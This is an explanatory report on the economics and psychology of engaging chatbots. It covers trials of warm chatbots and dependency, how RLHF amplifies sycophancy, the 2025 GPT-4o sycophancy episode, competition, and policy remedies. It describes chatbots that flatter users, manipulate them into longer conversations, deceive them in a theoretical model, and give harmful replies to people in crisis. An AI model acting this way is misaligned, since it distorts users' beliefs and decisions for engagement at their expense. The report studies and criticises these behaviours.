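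The tactics also differ in how much they make people want to stop using the app. In a final study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit. The reply in which the chatbot begged scored 70 out of 100 and the one in which it grabbed the user's arm scored 74, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint scored 43, about the same as the neutral reply. Customer reactions may therefore lead companies to drop the crudest appeals but keep the hint, which is the most effective tactic.

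### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, people talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial tested whether how much people want a chatbot can diverge from how much they like it, as happens in some addictions. Users of the warm versions became less enthusiastic about them, as the third section described, but more interested in AI companionship in future.

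Other measures of attachment fit this pattern. When conversations ended, users of warm versions were sadder than users of cold ones, by 6 points out of 100. This sadness grew over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the growth came in the last week, so some of it may be ordinary regret about losing the chatbot. Users also came to feel less understood, though one would expect that feeling to deepen in a friendship.

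The attachment brought no measurable benefit to health. The warm and cold groups ended up with the same average result on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05). They differed by 0.04 on a second score, for loneliness and social connection, but that gap could be due to chance. These margins rule out all but small effects in either direction. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

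The topic mattered at least as much as the warmth. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points, compared with about 6 for warmth. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be a missed benefit more than a harm, because the personal-matters group did about as well as people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group did better. But the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random, which makes the comparison between trials less reliable.

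Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. About a quarter of people would have shown this pattern if wanting and liking had each risen or fallen at random, so the comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. With a warm version and personal topics together, it was one more for every 11.

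If users' decision value d exceeded their true value v, we would expect them to want a chatbot more and more while enjoying it less and getting no healthier. But the same results could appear if users had acquired a taste for it. The warm versions were still slightly more engaging on the last day, and the researchers didn't ask users whether, on reflection, they wished they didn't want them.

### People who choose to use chatbots more

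The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a livelier "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

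Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report no significant effect of the voice or topic that participants were assigned. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The random assignment can't show whether heavier use caused these outcomes, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. For example, someone whose relationship breaks down in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also become lonelier, both because of the break-up.

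The trial has other limits. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it. Participants on average ended the month less lonely but also socialising less, and because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice users did better than text users after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment can mislead, because the voice itself may affect how long people talk. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, a hint that design influences heavy use.

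Phang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to examine more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, most conversations contained few signs of emotional involvement. Only the top tenth of these users showed such signs regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most of these users did not become more emotionally involved over time, but a small group did. An average over all users can therefore be a poor guide to the people most at risk.

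Lonely people are more likely to seek out companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a sample of student chatbot users in which 90% were lonely, a far higher share than among comparable students. Surveys may therefore find that companion users are lonelier than other people even if the chatbots don't make them lonelier.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

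Within the Replika group, people who longed more for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger effect on their relationships. However, the measure included both helpful and harmful effects, so it doesn't show that anyone's relationships suffered. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, so the trial provides little evidence about people who do.

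The longest study of those people is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later, and to confide in it more. Those who were still heavily involved after a year spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

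The statistical links are weak. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact. One standard deviation less contact went with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Together, these figures link one standard deviation of heavier use, through reduced contact, to well-being less than 0.03 standard deviations lower. The researchers also measured chatbot use, contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Chatbot use a year earlier did not directly predict later well-being.

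### Two weeks without AI

Another way to avoid the problem is to take the chatbot away from people who already use one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants during that time.

People who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person (0.18). Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not clearly change. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. This later figure is less reliable because only 442 people answered that survey, and those who had abstained were more likely to answer (76%) than the others (66%).

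Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Most (84%) used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The harm seems to come from what AI replaces. Some participants said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, while others had more free time or felt more present in conversation. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

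Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet probably doesn't consider the chat with a colleague they miss by doing so. That would make the missed chat an internality, and partly an externality, since the colleague misses it too. But the participants knew they were giving something up and may have made an effort to be sociable. Afterwards they said they were using AI less than the other group, which would suggest that they had reconsidered its value, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

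### Relief from loneliness, and who gets it

Companion chatbots can make people feel better in the short run. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a similar result. According to *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a review of why people use such products, users report the most relief when they have few social contacts or feel anxious around people.

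Some users also value the relationship after long use. Among the 331 people in Zhang and colleagues' study who were still using chatbots after a year, 42% described theirs as a supportive companion, slightly more than at the start. Someone who knows the chatbot that well and would choose it again on reflection isn't making a mistake just because an observer finds the relationship sad.

A companion chatbot can both help and harm the same person. A shy man who talks to one may feel less alone that night but, after a year of such nights, have fewer friends to call. The relief is easier to notice than the loss of friends. Herrnstein's diner eats too much caviar for the same reason, because the immediate pleasure is easier to notice than the later loss. So far, the evidence that chatbot use leads to fewer friendships is mostly correlational. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the milder claim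 that the immediate relief fades over time and users gain no lasting benefit.

There is also a theoretical argument that a manipulative companion need not harm its user. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a chatbot that profits from conversation and can tell whether the user is low. Suppose he is low on 30% of evenings (p = 0.3) but can't tell which. He wants to talk only if the chance that he is low is at least 60% (x = 0.6), so he never talks if left to himself.

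The chatbot does best for its owner by telling him he is low whenever he is, and also on a share of his good evenings:

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x = 3/7 × 2/3 = 2/7

He then hears that he is low on half of all evenings, and on 60% of those it is true, so he is just willing to talk. In the model, he gains 0.6 from a good evening spent on something else and 0.4 from talking on a bad one. His average gain works out as follows:

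- With no chatbot, he enjoys his good evenings and gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- With the misleading chatbot, he gets 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- With an honest chatbot, he would get 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception raises engagement without leaving the user worse off. He is no worse off than he would be without a chatbot, but to keep him talking, the company has deprived him of all the benefit an honest chatbot would have given him. He avoids a loss only because he knows how often the chatbot lies. If he believed it completely and it told him every night that he was low, he would talk every night and get 0.12.

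### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Attachment isn't harmful in itself. People grieve for their dogs without wishing they had never owned one. Saying that users are addicted is a stronger claim, because addiction implies damage. Under the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, people have gaming disorder only if they lose control of their gaming, put it before other interests and daily activities, and carry on despite bad consequences, typically over 12 months. Shen and colleagues cite critics who doubt that anyone has shown comparable damage from chatbots.

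Their own analysis of Reddit posts gives examples of people who believe they have suffered it. They identify three patterns: escaping into role-play, treating the chatbot as a companion, and following an endless trail of questions. In all three, people get exactly what they want from a chatbot with very little effort. Some people describe quitting and relapsing. When someone deletes an app after careful thought and reinstalls it on a bad night, there is good reason to trust the first choice over the second. The case for an internality is strong for these users, however many there are.

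Questionnaires may not show how many chatbot users are dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, yet as a group these 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales. They described dependence as constant use, saving effort and handing tasks to AI, and they worried about losing their own abilities. A scale built around emotional attachment would not measure that worry.

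The table applies the first section's test to the main findings.

| Finding | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Some users quit and relapse (Shen and colleagues) | An internality for those users, of unknown frequency |
| Hints at goodbye keep people talking without raising enjoyment (De Freitas and colleagues) | Probably a small internality, though the researchers prompted the goodbye |
| Giving up AI slightly reduces loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | A small social cost that users may overlook, mostly from everyday tasks |
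| Warm chatbots increase the wish for AI companionship but not health (Kirk and colleagues) | Attachment; an internality is possible but not shown |
| Heavier users do worse over four weeks (Fang and colleagues) | A correlation |
| People still heavily involved after a year have lower well-being (Zhang and colleagues) | A correlation |

### Teenagers and people in crisis

The test assumes an adult with a settled standard. A 14-year-old's standard is still forming, partly through the friendships that a chatbot might replace, so comparing what teenagers choose with what they would choose on reflection is less informative. Parents and lawmakers don't usually wait for a measurement of b before limiting what children can buy.

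A 2025 national survey by Robb and Mann, cited by Zhang and colleagues in September 2026, found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half said they used one at least a few times a month. Using a companion does not mean depending on it, but if even 2% of teenagers became seriously attached to one, that would average one student in every two classrooms of 25.

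Evidence on the effects is thin. Kirk, Guingrich, De Freitas and their colleagues all recruited adults. Shen and colleagues mention an analysis of Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17, which found that adolescents were increasingly likely to become too attached. Many had started using the chatbots for emotional support or creative writing. By contrast, PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* reports on students who turned to chatbots when lonely or in a bad mood. Those who often used them socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

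People in acute distress may have a settled view of what is good for them but be unable to act on it, so the fact that they keep talking to a chatbot, or say that it helps, is not reliable evidence that it does. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies. Such replies are safety failures, whatever the user prefers. Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of young users have led to lawsuits, which a later section covers, but they also cite accounts of chatbots easing suicidal thoughts.

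Trials like these can't weigh those outcomes against each other. Researchers have to protect their participants, as Kirk and colleagues did with continuous monitoring, and the worst outcomes are too rare to show up in a few thousand people. If none of a trial's 2,000 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. A rate of one in 100,000 would mean 9,000 people harmed among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. To detect harm that rare, researchers would need records from companies, hospitals and coroners.

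## How users' approval shapes models, and whether competition corrects it

Companies also record which answers people like and use these records to train their models. A small bias in what people like can therefore become a strong tendency in a chatbot. Competition might correct this tendency or help preserve it.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then turns it into an assistant, in a stage called post-training. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

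1. People see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer.
2. A preference model learns from their choices to give every answer a score. The bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher-scoring answer.
3. The assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how these steps can magnify a bias. As an invented example, suppose users ask about business plans whose sales forecasts are too high. Before training, the model endorses the forecast half the time and corrects it the other half. Twenty raters each compare an endorsement with a correction, and eleven choose the endorsement and nine the correction.

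Under the usual preference model, this result means that endorsement scores higher by ln(11/9), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by (11/9)^β, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

| Strength of training (β) | Odds of endorsing the forecast | Share of answers that endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
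| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

When eleven of twenty raters prefer the response that endorses a bad forecast, strong training makes the model endorse such forecasts almost every time. If eleven had chosen the correction instead, training at a strength of 10 would have cut endorsements to 12%. If the majority favoured endorsement but the model had endorsed bad forecasts only 1% of the time before training, it would do so only 7% of the time afterwards.

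Real answers vary in how they agree. Suppose one endorsement in ten is so absurd that raters prefer it to a correction only 5% of the time, but they still prefer the other nine 55% of the time, as before. Endorsements now score lower than corrections on average. Training at a strength of 10 would eliminate the absurd endorsements, but the model would still endorse forecasts 87% of the time because training favours the best-scoring answers, which are the plausible endorsements. Human approval may therefore be better at removing crude flattery than believable flattery.

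Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those questions and fell on the others. So these models usually scored correction higher, at least on questions with a known answer.

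Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are an especially risky source of training data, since everyone who presses one is judging a reply to their own message.

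### The early evidence, and what has changed since

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, but the effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

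The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer won 45% of the time. The test was difficult because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

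Training Claude 2 with this preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But sycophancy was already present when that stage of training began, so human approval could not have been the only cause.

Developers now use other signals besides users' approval. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues note that post-training often includes examples generated from a written specification or constitution, though human feedback still plays a central part. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its reward signals include correctness, safety, adherence to its published guidelines and whether users like the answer. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

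Even so, models seem to learn to back down during post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was rare in models trained only to predict text, but it appeared in every post-trained version. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training also includes imitating sample answers, so this finding doesn't show how much of the problem comes from human approval.

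### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) shows what users approve of outside the laboratory. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with ones they don't really hold, or leading them to act against their values. For example, someone might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude might say yes after hearing only one side. A second copy of Claude rated each conversation from "none" to "severe".

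Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases of each were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, which users had usually asked for with questions such as "am I wrong?" These ratings describe potential harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

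To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was similar across topics.

These ratings don't prove that users liked the harmful part, because users rated whole conversations. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. But if users had noticed the problem and disliked it, they should have rated these conversations below average.

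Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't truly their own. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users showed no regret.

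The low ratings after regret are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. A company that waited to ask for ratings until users had seen the results would learn about messages they regretted sending, but it might not learn about the baker who loses her savings and still thinks her plan was good.

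In the same ratings data, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, although Anthropic says sycophancy was declining across its models. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun submitting ratings.

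The researchers then checked whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reward the same behaviour. Claude wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to pick the best. The share of picked replies that were disempowering changed little when there were more to choose from.

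A preference model can therefore be less biased than users' own ratings. But training with a neutral one, like training on the raters split ten to ten in the earlier example, would neither strengthen the habit nor remove it. The test conversations were also artificial, and the model that classified the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

### The GPT-4o episode

Users' approval can mislead a company even when it runs many other checks, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

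The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and has not said how much of the effect came from the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about how the model behaved:

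- Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It monitored the update for two days, including users' feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something had gone wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use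 of ChatGPT changes over time.

In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ordinary ChatGPT accounts without a transition period. Users complained, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025). Within a day or so, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, in posts quoted by Willison (2025). By 12 August it was available to all paying users. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

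OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update more than three months before users demanded GPT-4o back, so their protests aren't evidence that they wanted that version. OpenAI (2026) says that subscribers preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. Some may have been attached to GPT-4o in a way that harmed them, while others reasonably objected to losing a tool overnight. We can't tell from the protests how many there were of each.

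OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more ways to adjust the chatbot's personality, including its warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share was presumably higher among paying customers, since OpenAI had restored the model only for them.

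Users protested again. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, who said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". This time OpenAI withdrew the model anyway, although business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

The two decisions suggest that a company can resist its most attached customers when few remain and a newer product offers some of what they liked. The episode also shows that different measures of users' approval can conflict. The ratings and the small trial favoured the April update, but OpenAI also relied on users' feedback to recognise its mistake. People may enjoy one flattering answer but dislike a chatbot that keeps flattering them.

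### Why a more candid rival may not win

A competitor could try to win OpenAI's customers by advertising a chatbot that doesn't flatter. Economists have found several reasons this kind of strategy can fail.

Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 paper *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* uses the example of a hotel. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls. These are assumed, for simplicity, to cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras and warns travellers about Hilton's charges.

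A traveller who hears the warning can still book at Hilton and avoid the extras, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. If this inconvenience costs her $10, her stay costs $90 in all, compared with $100 at Transparent. The warning helps her and hurts Hilton, but Transparent gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Neither company has a reason to educate customers, even if advertising is free.

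A companion app could work in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot costs $10 a month per user to run. A flattering app charges $6 and makes another $4 from in-app purchases during late-night conversations that users didn't plan. A plain rival charges $10 and warns people about the late nights. If a user who hears the warning can avoid the late nights by setting a timer, and minds the bother as much as losing $1, she will stay with the flattering app for the equivalent of $7 rather than switch and pay $10. The rival has paid for a warning that made its competitor's app a better deal for her.

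This argument depends on the problem being easy to avoid. If she would pay $5 to be spared the effort of sticking to the timer, the flattering app effectively costs her $11, and the rival can win her over with its warning. The candid rival should therefore appeal most to people who know that they have trouble stopping.

It will work less well on people who like the flattery. Gabaix and Laibson's travellers dislike parking fees and try to avoid them once they know about them. A warning about flattery may barely change the decision value d. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a warning made people only slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again.

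News offers a closer comparison, because readers can enjoy coverage that misleads them. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant their stories. In their model, when readers share a belief, competition lowers prices but doesn't make newspapers accurate, because they all slant the same way. When readers disagree, newspapers divide up the market and slant towards the extremes.

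The baker's plan shows why a more accurate chatbot can lose customers. Suppose her shop has a 40% chance of success and she thinks the chance is 80%. She dislikes an estimate more the further it is from the truth and the further it is from her own view. If the two distances matter equally to her, and her dislike grows with the square of each, she will like an estimate of 60% best. A chatbot that tells her 40% will lose her to one that tells her 60%. Once every chatbot tells her 60%, they can compete only on price and other features.

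Comparing several chatbots may do less to correct bias than comparing several newspapers. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that someone who reads all the papers on a divisive topic can form an unbiased view, because their slants differ. But every chatbot can adapt to its user, so if the baker asks three of them about her plan in the same hopeful words, all three may favour it. She would do better to reverse the slant of her question, as some of the Reddit users did.

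### How engagement can rise as users lose

Even a company that wants its users to be happy can make them worse off if it judges success by engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), using a model in which the company sees only how long users stay and the users have inconsistent preferences. One side of a person impulsively takes whatever is tempting next, while the other thinks ahead and considers whether it is worth the time.

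In a simplified example, a man uses a chatbot every evening. The first 10 minutes are worth 4 cents a minute to him. Each minute after that costs him 2 cents in lost sleep, but there is some chance that impulse will keep him there for another. He stays an average of one extra minute if that chance is 50% each time, and nine if it is 90%.

| Version of the chatbot | Useful minutes | Chance of staying each extra minute | Total minutes on average | Value to the user |
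|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 50% | 11 | 38 cents |
| More tempting | 10 | 90% | 19 | 22 cents |
| Most tempting | 10 | 95% | 29 | 2 cents |
| More useful | 15 | 50% | 16 | 58 cents |

The more useful version of the chatbot and the more tempting one both increase the time he spends on it, but only the more useful one makes him better off. A company that tested the two and kept the one he used longer would choose the more tempting version, which is worth 36 cents less to him each evening.

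The company may get no warning before he leaves, because its measurements would show steady improvement until then. If the chance of staying rises to 96%, he spends 34 minutes a night on average and loses 8 cents. In a calm moment he might then delete the app, and his use would drop from its highest level to nothing.

### Buyers and business models that favour candour

Some customers pay for accuracy. A firm that buys a chatbot to check contracts loses money when the chatbot misses a clause, and the manager who buys it isn't the person being flattered. Separating the buyer from the user removes much of the internality, the harm people do to themselves without taking it into account. If a developer sells the same model to businesses and the public, ordinary users may benefit too. But developers can give the model a different personality for each group, and employees who like being flattered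 may give the flattering product better reviews.

Users also find out quickly when some answers are wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied news outlets that slant their reports because readers take agreement with their existing beliefs as a sign of quality. In their model, slant is weaker when readers get independent evidence of the truth, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it. Software developers get such evidence whenever they run a chatbot's code, and about 40% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed involved software development. But someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated their sister badly may never get independent evidence.

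Two theoretical papers are more optimistic about competition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers chatbots whose providers have different aims, such as chatbots that each favour a different drug company's products. Under certain conditions, a user who consults several of them can do as well as with one chatbot that serves only the user's interests. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to users who want different things. It finds that competition can serve each user well if providers tailor their chatbots to individuals. Under the same conditions, users may get uninformative answers if every provider must offer everyone the same chatbot.

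These results apply better to hidden sales pitches than to flattery. Rival drug companies promote different products, so their biases can offset each other, but chatbots that all flatter the user share the same bias. The models behind these results also assume that users choose providers according to their true interests. If users choose by a measure d that differs from their true interest v, tailoring can give them more of whatever inflates d.

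A scandal can push companies to fix a model when ordinary competition doesn't. OpenAI began withdrawing its April update within four days. But that update's flattery was blatant enough for users to notice, and a chatbot that leaves out inconvenient facts in a friendly tone may never cause a scandal. Outsiders know little about how companies weigh flattery against revenue. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists among the questions still open that August whether companies had tested how sycophancy affects retention and paid subscriptions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users don't want more flattery than they get, but users may still reward more than is good for them.

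A company has less reason to prolong conversations if it sells subscriptions than if it sells advertising. Suppose that an hour of chat costs the company 5 cents to provide. If a subscriber paying $20 a month goes from 20 hours of chat a month to 40, the company spends another dollar and earns nothing extra. With advertising, the additional 20 hours are profitable if the ads bring in more than 5 cents an hour.

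Subscriptions still give a company a reason to keep users attached, because people renew according to how much they want the product at the time. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some subscribers cancelled, which showed that withdrawing a model users are attached to can lose revenue. OpenAI restored it within days. Subscriptions reward usefulness only to the extent that users can tell, when they renew, whether a model is useful or merely charming.

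OpenAI introduced ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, days before it retired GPT-4o, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). Ads can make longer conversations with free users, which otherwise mostly add to OpenAI's costs, a source of revenue, so the company has more to gain from keeping those users talking.

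## Choosing a remedy: information, taxes, limits and bans compared

Competition may leave people with chatbots that flatter them or keep them talking too long. Governments, parents and users have other remedies, but the standard remedies for hidden quality and for externalities fit this problem badly.

Certification gives buyers information they would have wanted. If the baker had seen a certificate showing how often the lease chatbot leaves out clauses, she would have picked another. But a certificate based on users' satisfaction only shows people that they will enjoy being flattered. Most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* chose the flattering chatbot even after trying the alternatives. Similarly, a money-back guarantee fails because satisfied customers don't ask for refunds. Outside testers can still reveal when a chatbot presents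 facts one-sidedly, which users can't see for themselves.

Liability to third parties does little when the harm falls on the user. A competitor could sue over fake reviews, but when a chatbot praises a baker's bad plan, only the baker loses money, and she might still think the chatbot was excellent. When a chatbot discourages a user from apologising to a friend after a quarrel, the friend is harmed too, but would have to prove that the chatbot prevented the apology.

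The usual tax on externalities also applies to harm people do to themselves. Allcott and Sunstein point out that if b stood for harm to someone else, their model would be the textbook case for taxing pollution. But b is harder to measure, because people can complain about a neighbour's smoke but usually can't say how large their own bias is.

### One app and a hundred users

Suppose an app costs $10 a month per user to supply and sells at that price. Its true value to 100 people is spread evenly from $0 to $20. Half have no bias, and the other half overestimate its value by $10 (b = $10). The surplus is the app's true value to those who buy it, minus the cost of supplying them.

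With no policy, the 25 unbiased people to whom the app is worth more than $10 buy it and gain $5 each on average, or $125 in total. All 50 biased people buy it, because even someone who gets nothing from the app thinks it is worth $10. Half of them gain a total of $125 and the other half lose $125, so the surplus for the whole population is $125.

A $5 tax raises the price to $15. At that price, 12.5 unbiased people buy the app, and it is worth $17.50 to them on average, which is $7.50 more than it costs to supply. Biased people buy if the app's true value to them is above $5, so 37.5 of them buy, with an average true value of $12.50, or $2.50 above cost. The tax payments themselves don't reduce the surplus as long as the government returns the revenue to the public.

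| Measure | Surplus of the 50 unbiased people | Surplus of the 50 biased people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 25 × $5 = $125 | 50 × $0 = $0 | $125 |
| Information that leaves the bias intact | 25 × $5 = $125 | 50 × $0 = $0 | $125 |
| $5 tax, revenue returned | 12.5 × $7.50 = $93.75 | 37.5 × $2.50 = $93.75 | $187.50 |
| Information that halves the bias | 25 × $5 = $125 | 37.5 × $2.50 = $93.75 | $218.75 |
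| A measure that removes only the bias | 25 × $5 = $125 | 25 × $5 = $125 | $250 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Halving the bias removes three quarters of the harm, because the harm grows with the square of the bias. Information that removes only half the bias can therefore do more good than the best tax. But the warnings about flattery described earlier had so little effect on users' judgement that they may belong in the second row.

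### How high the tax should be

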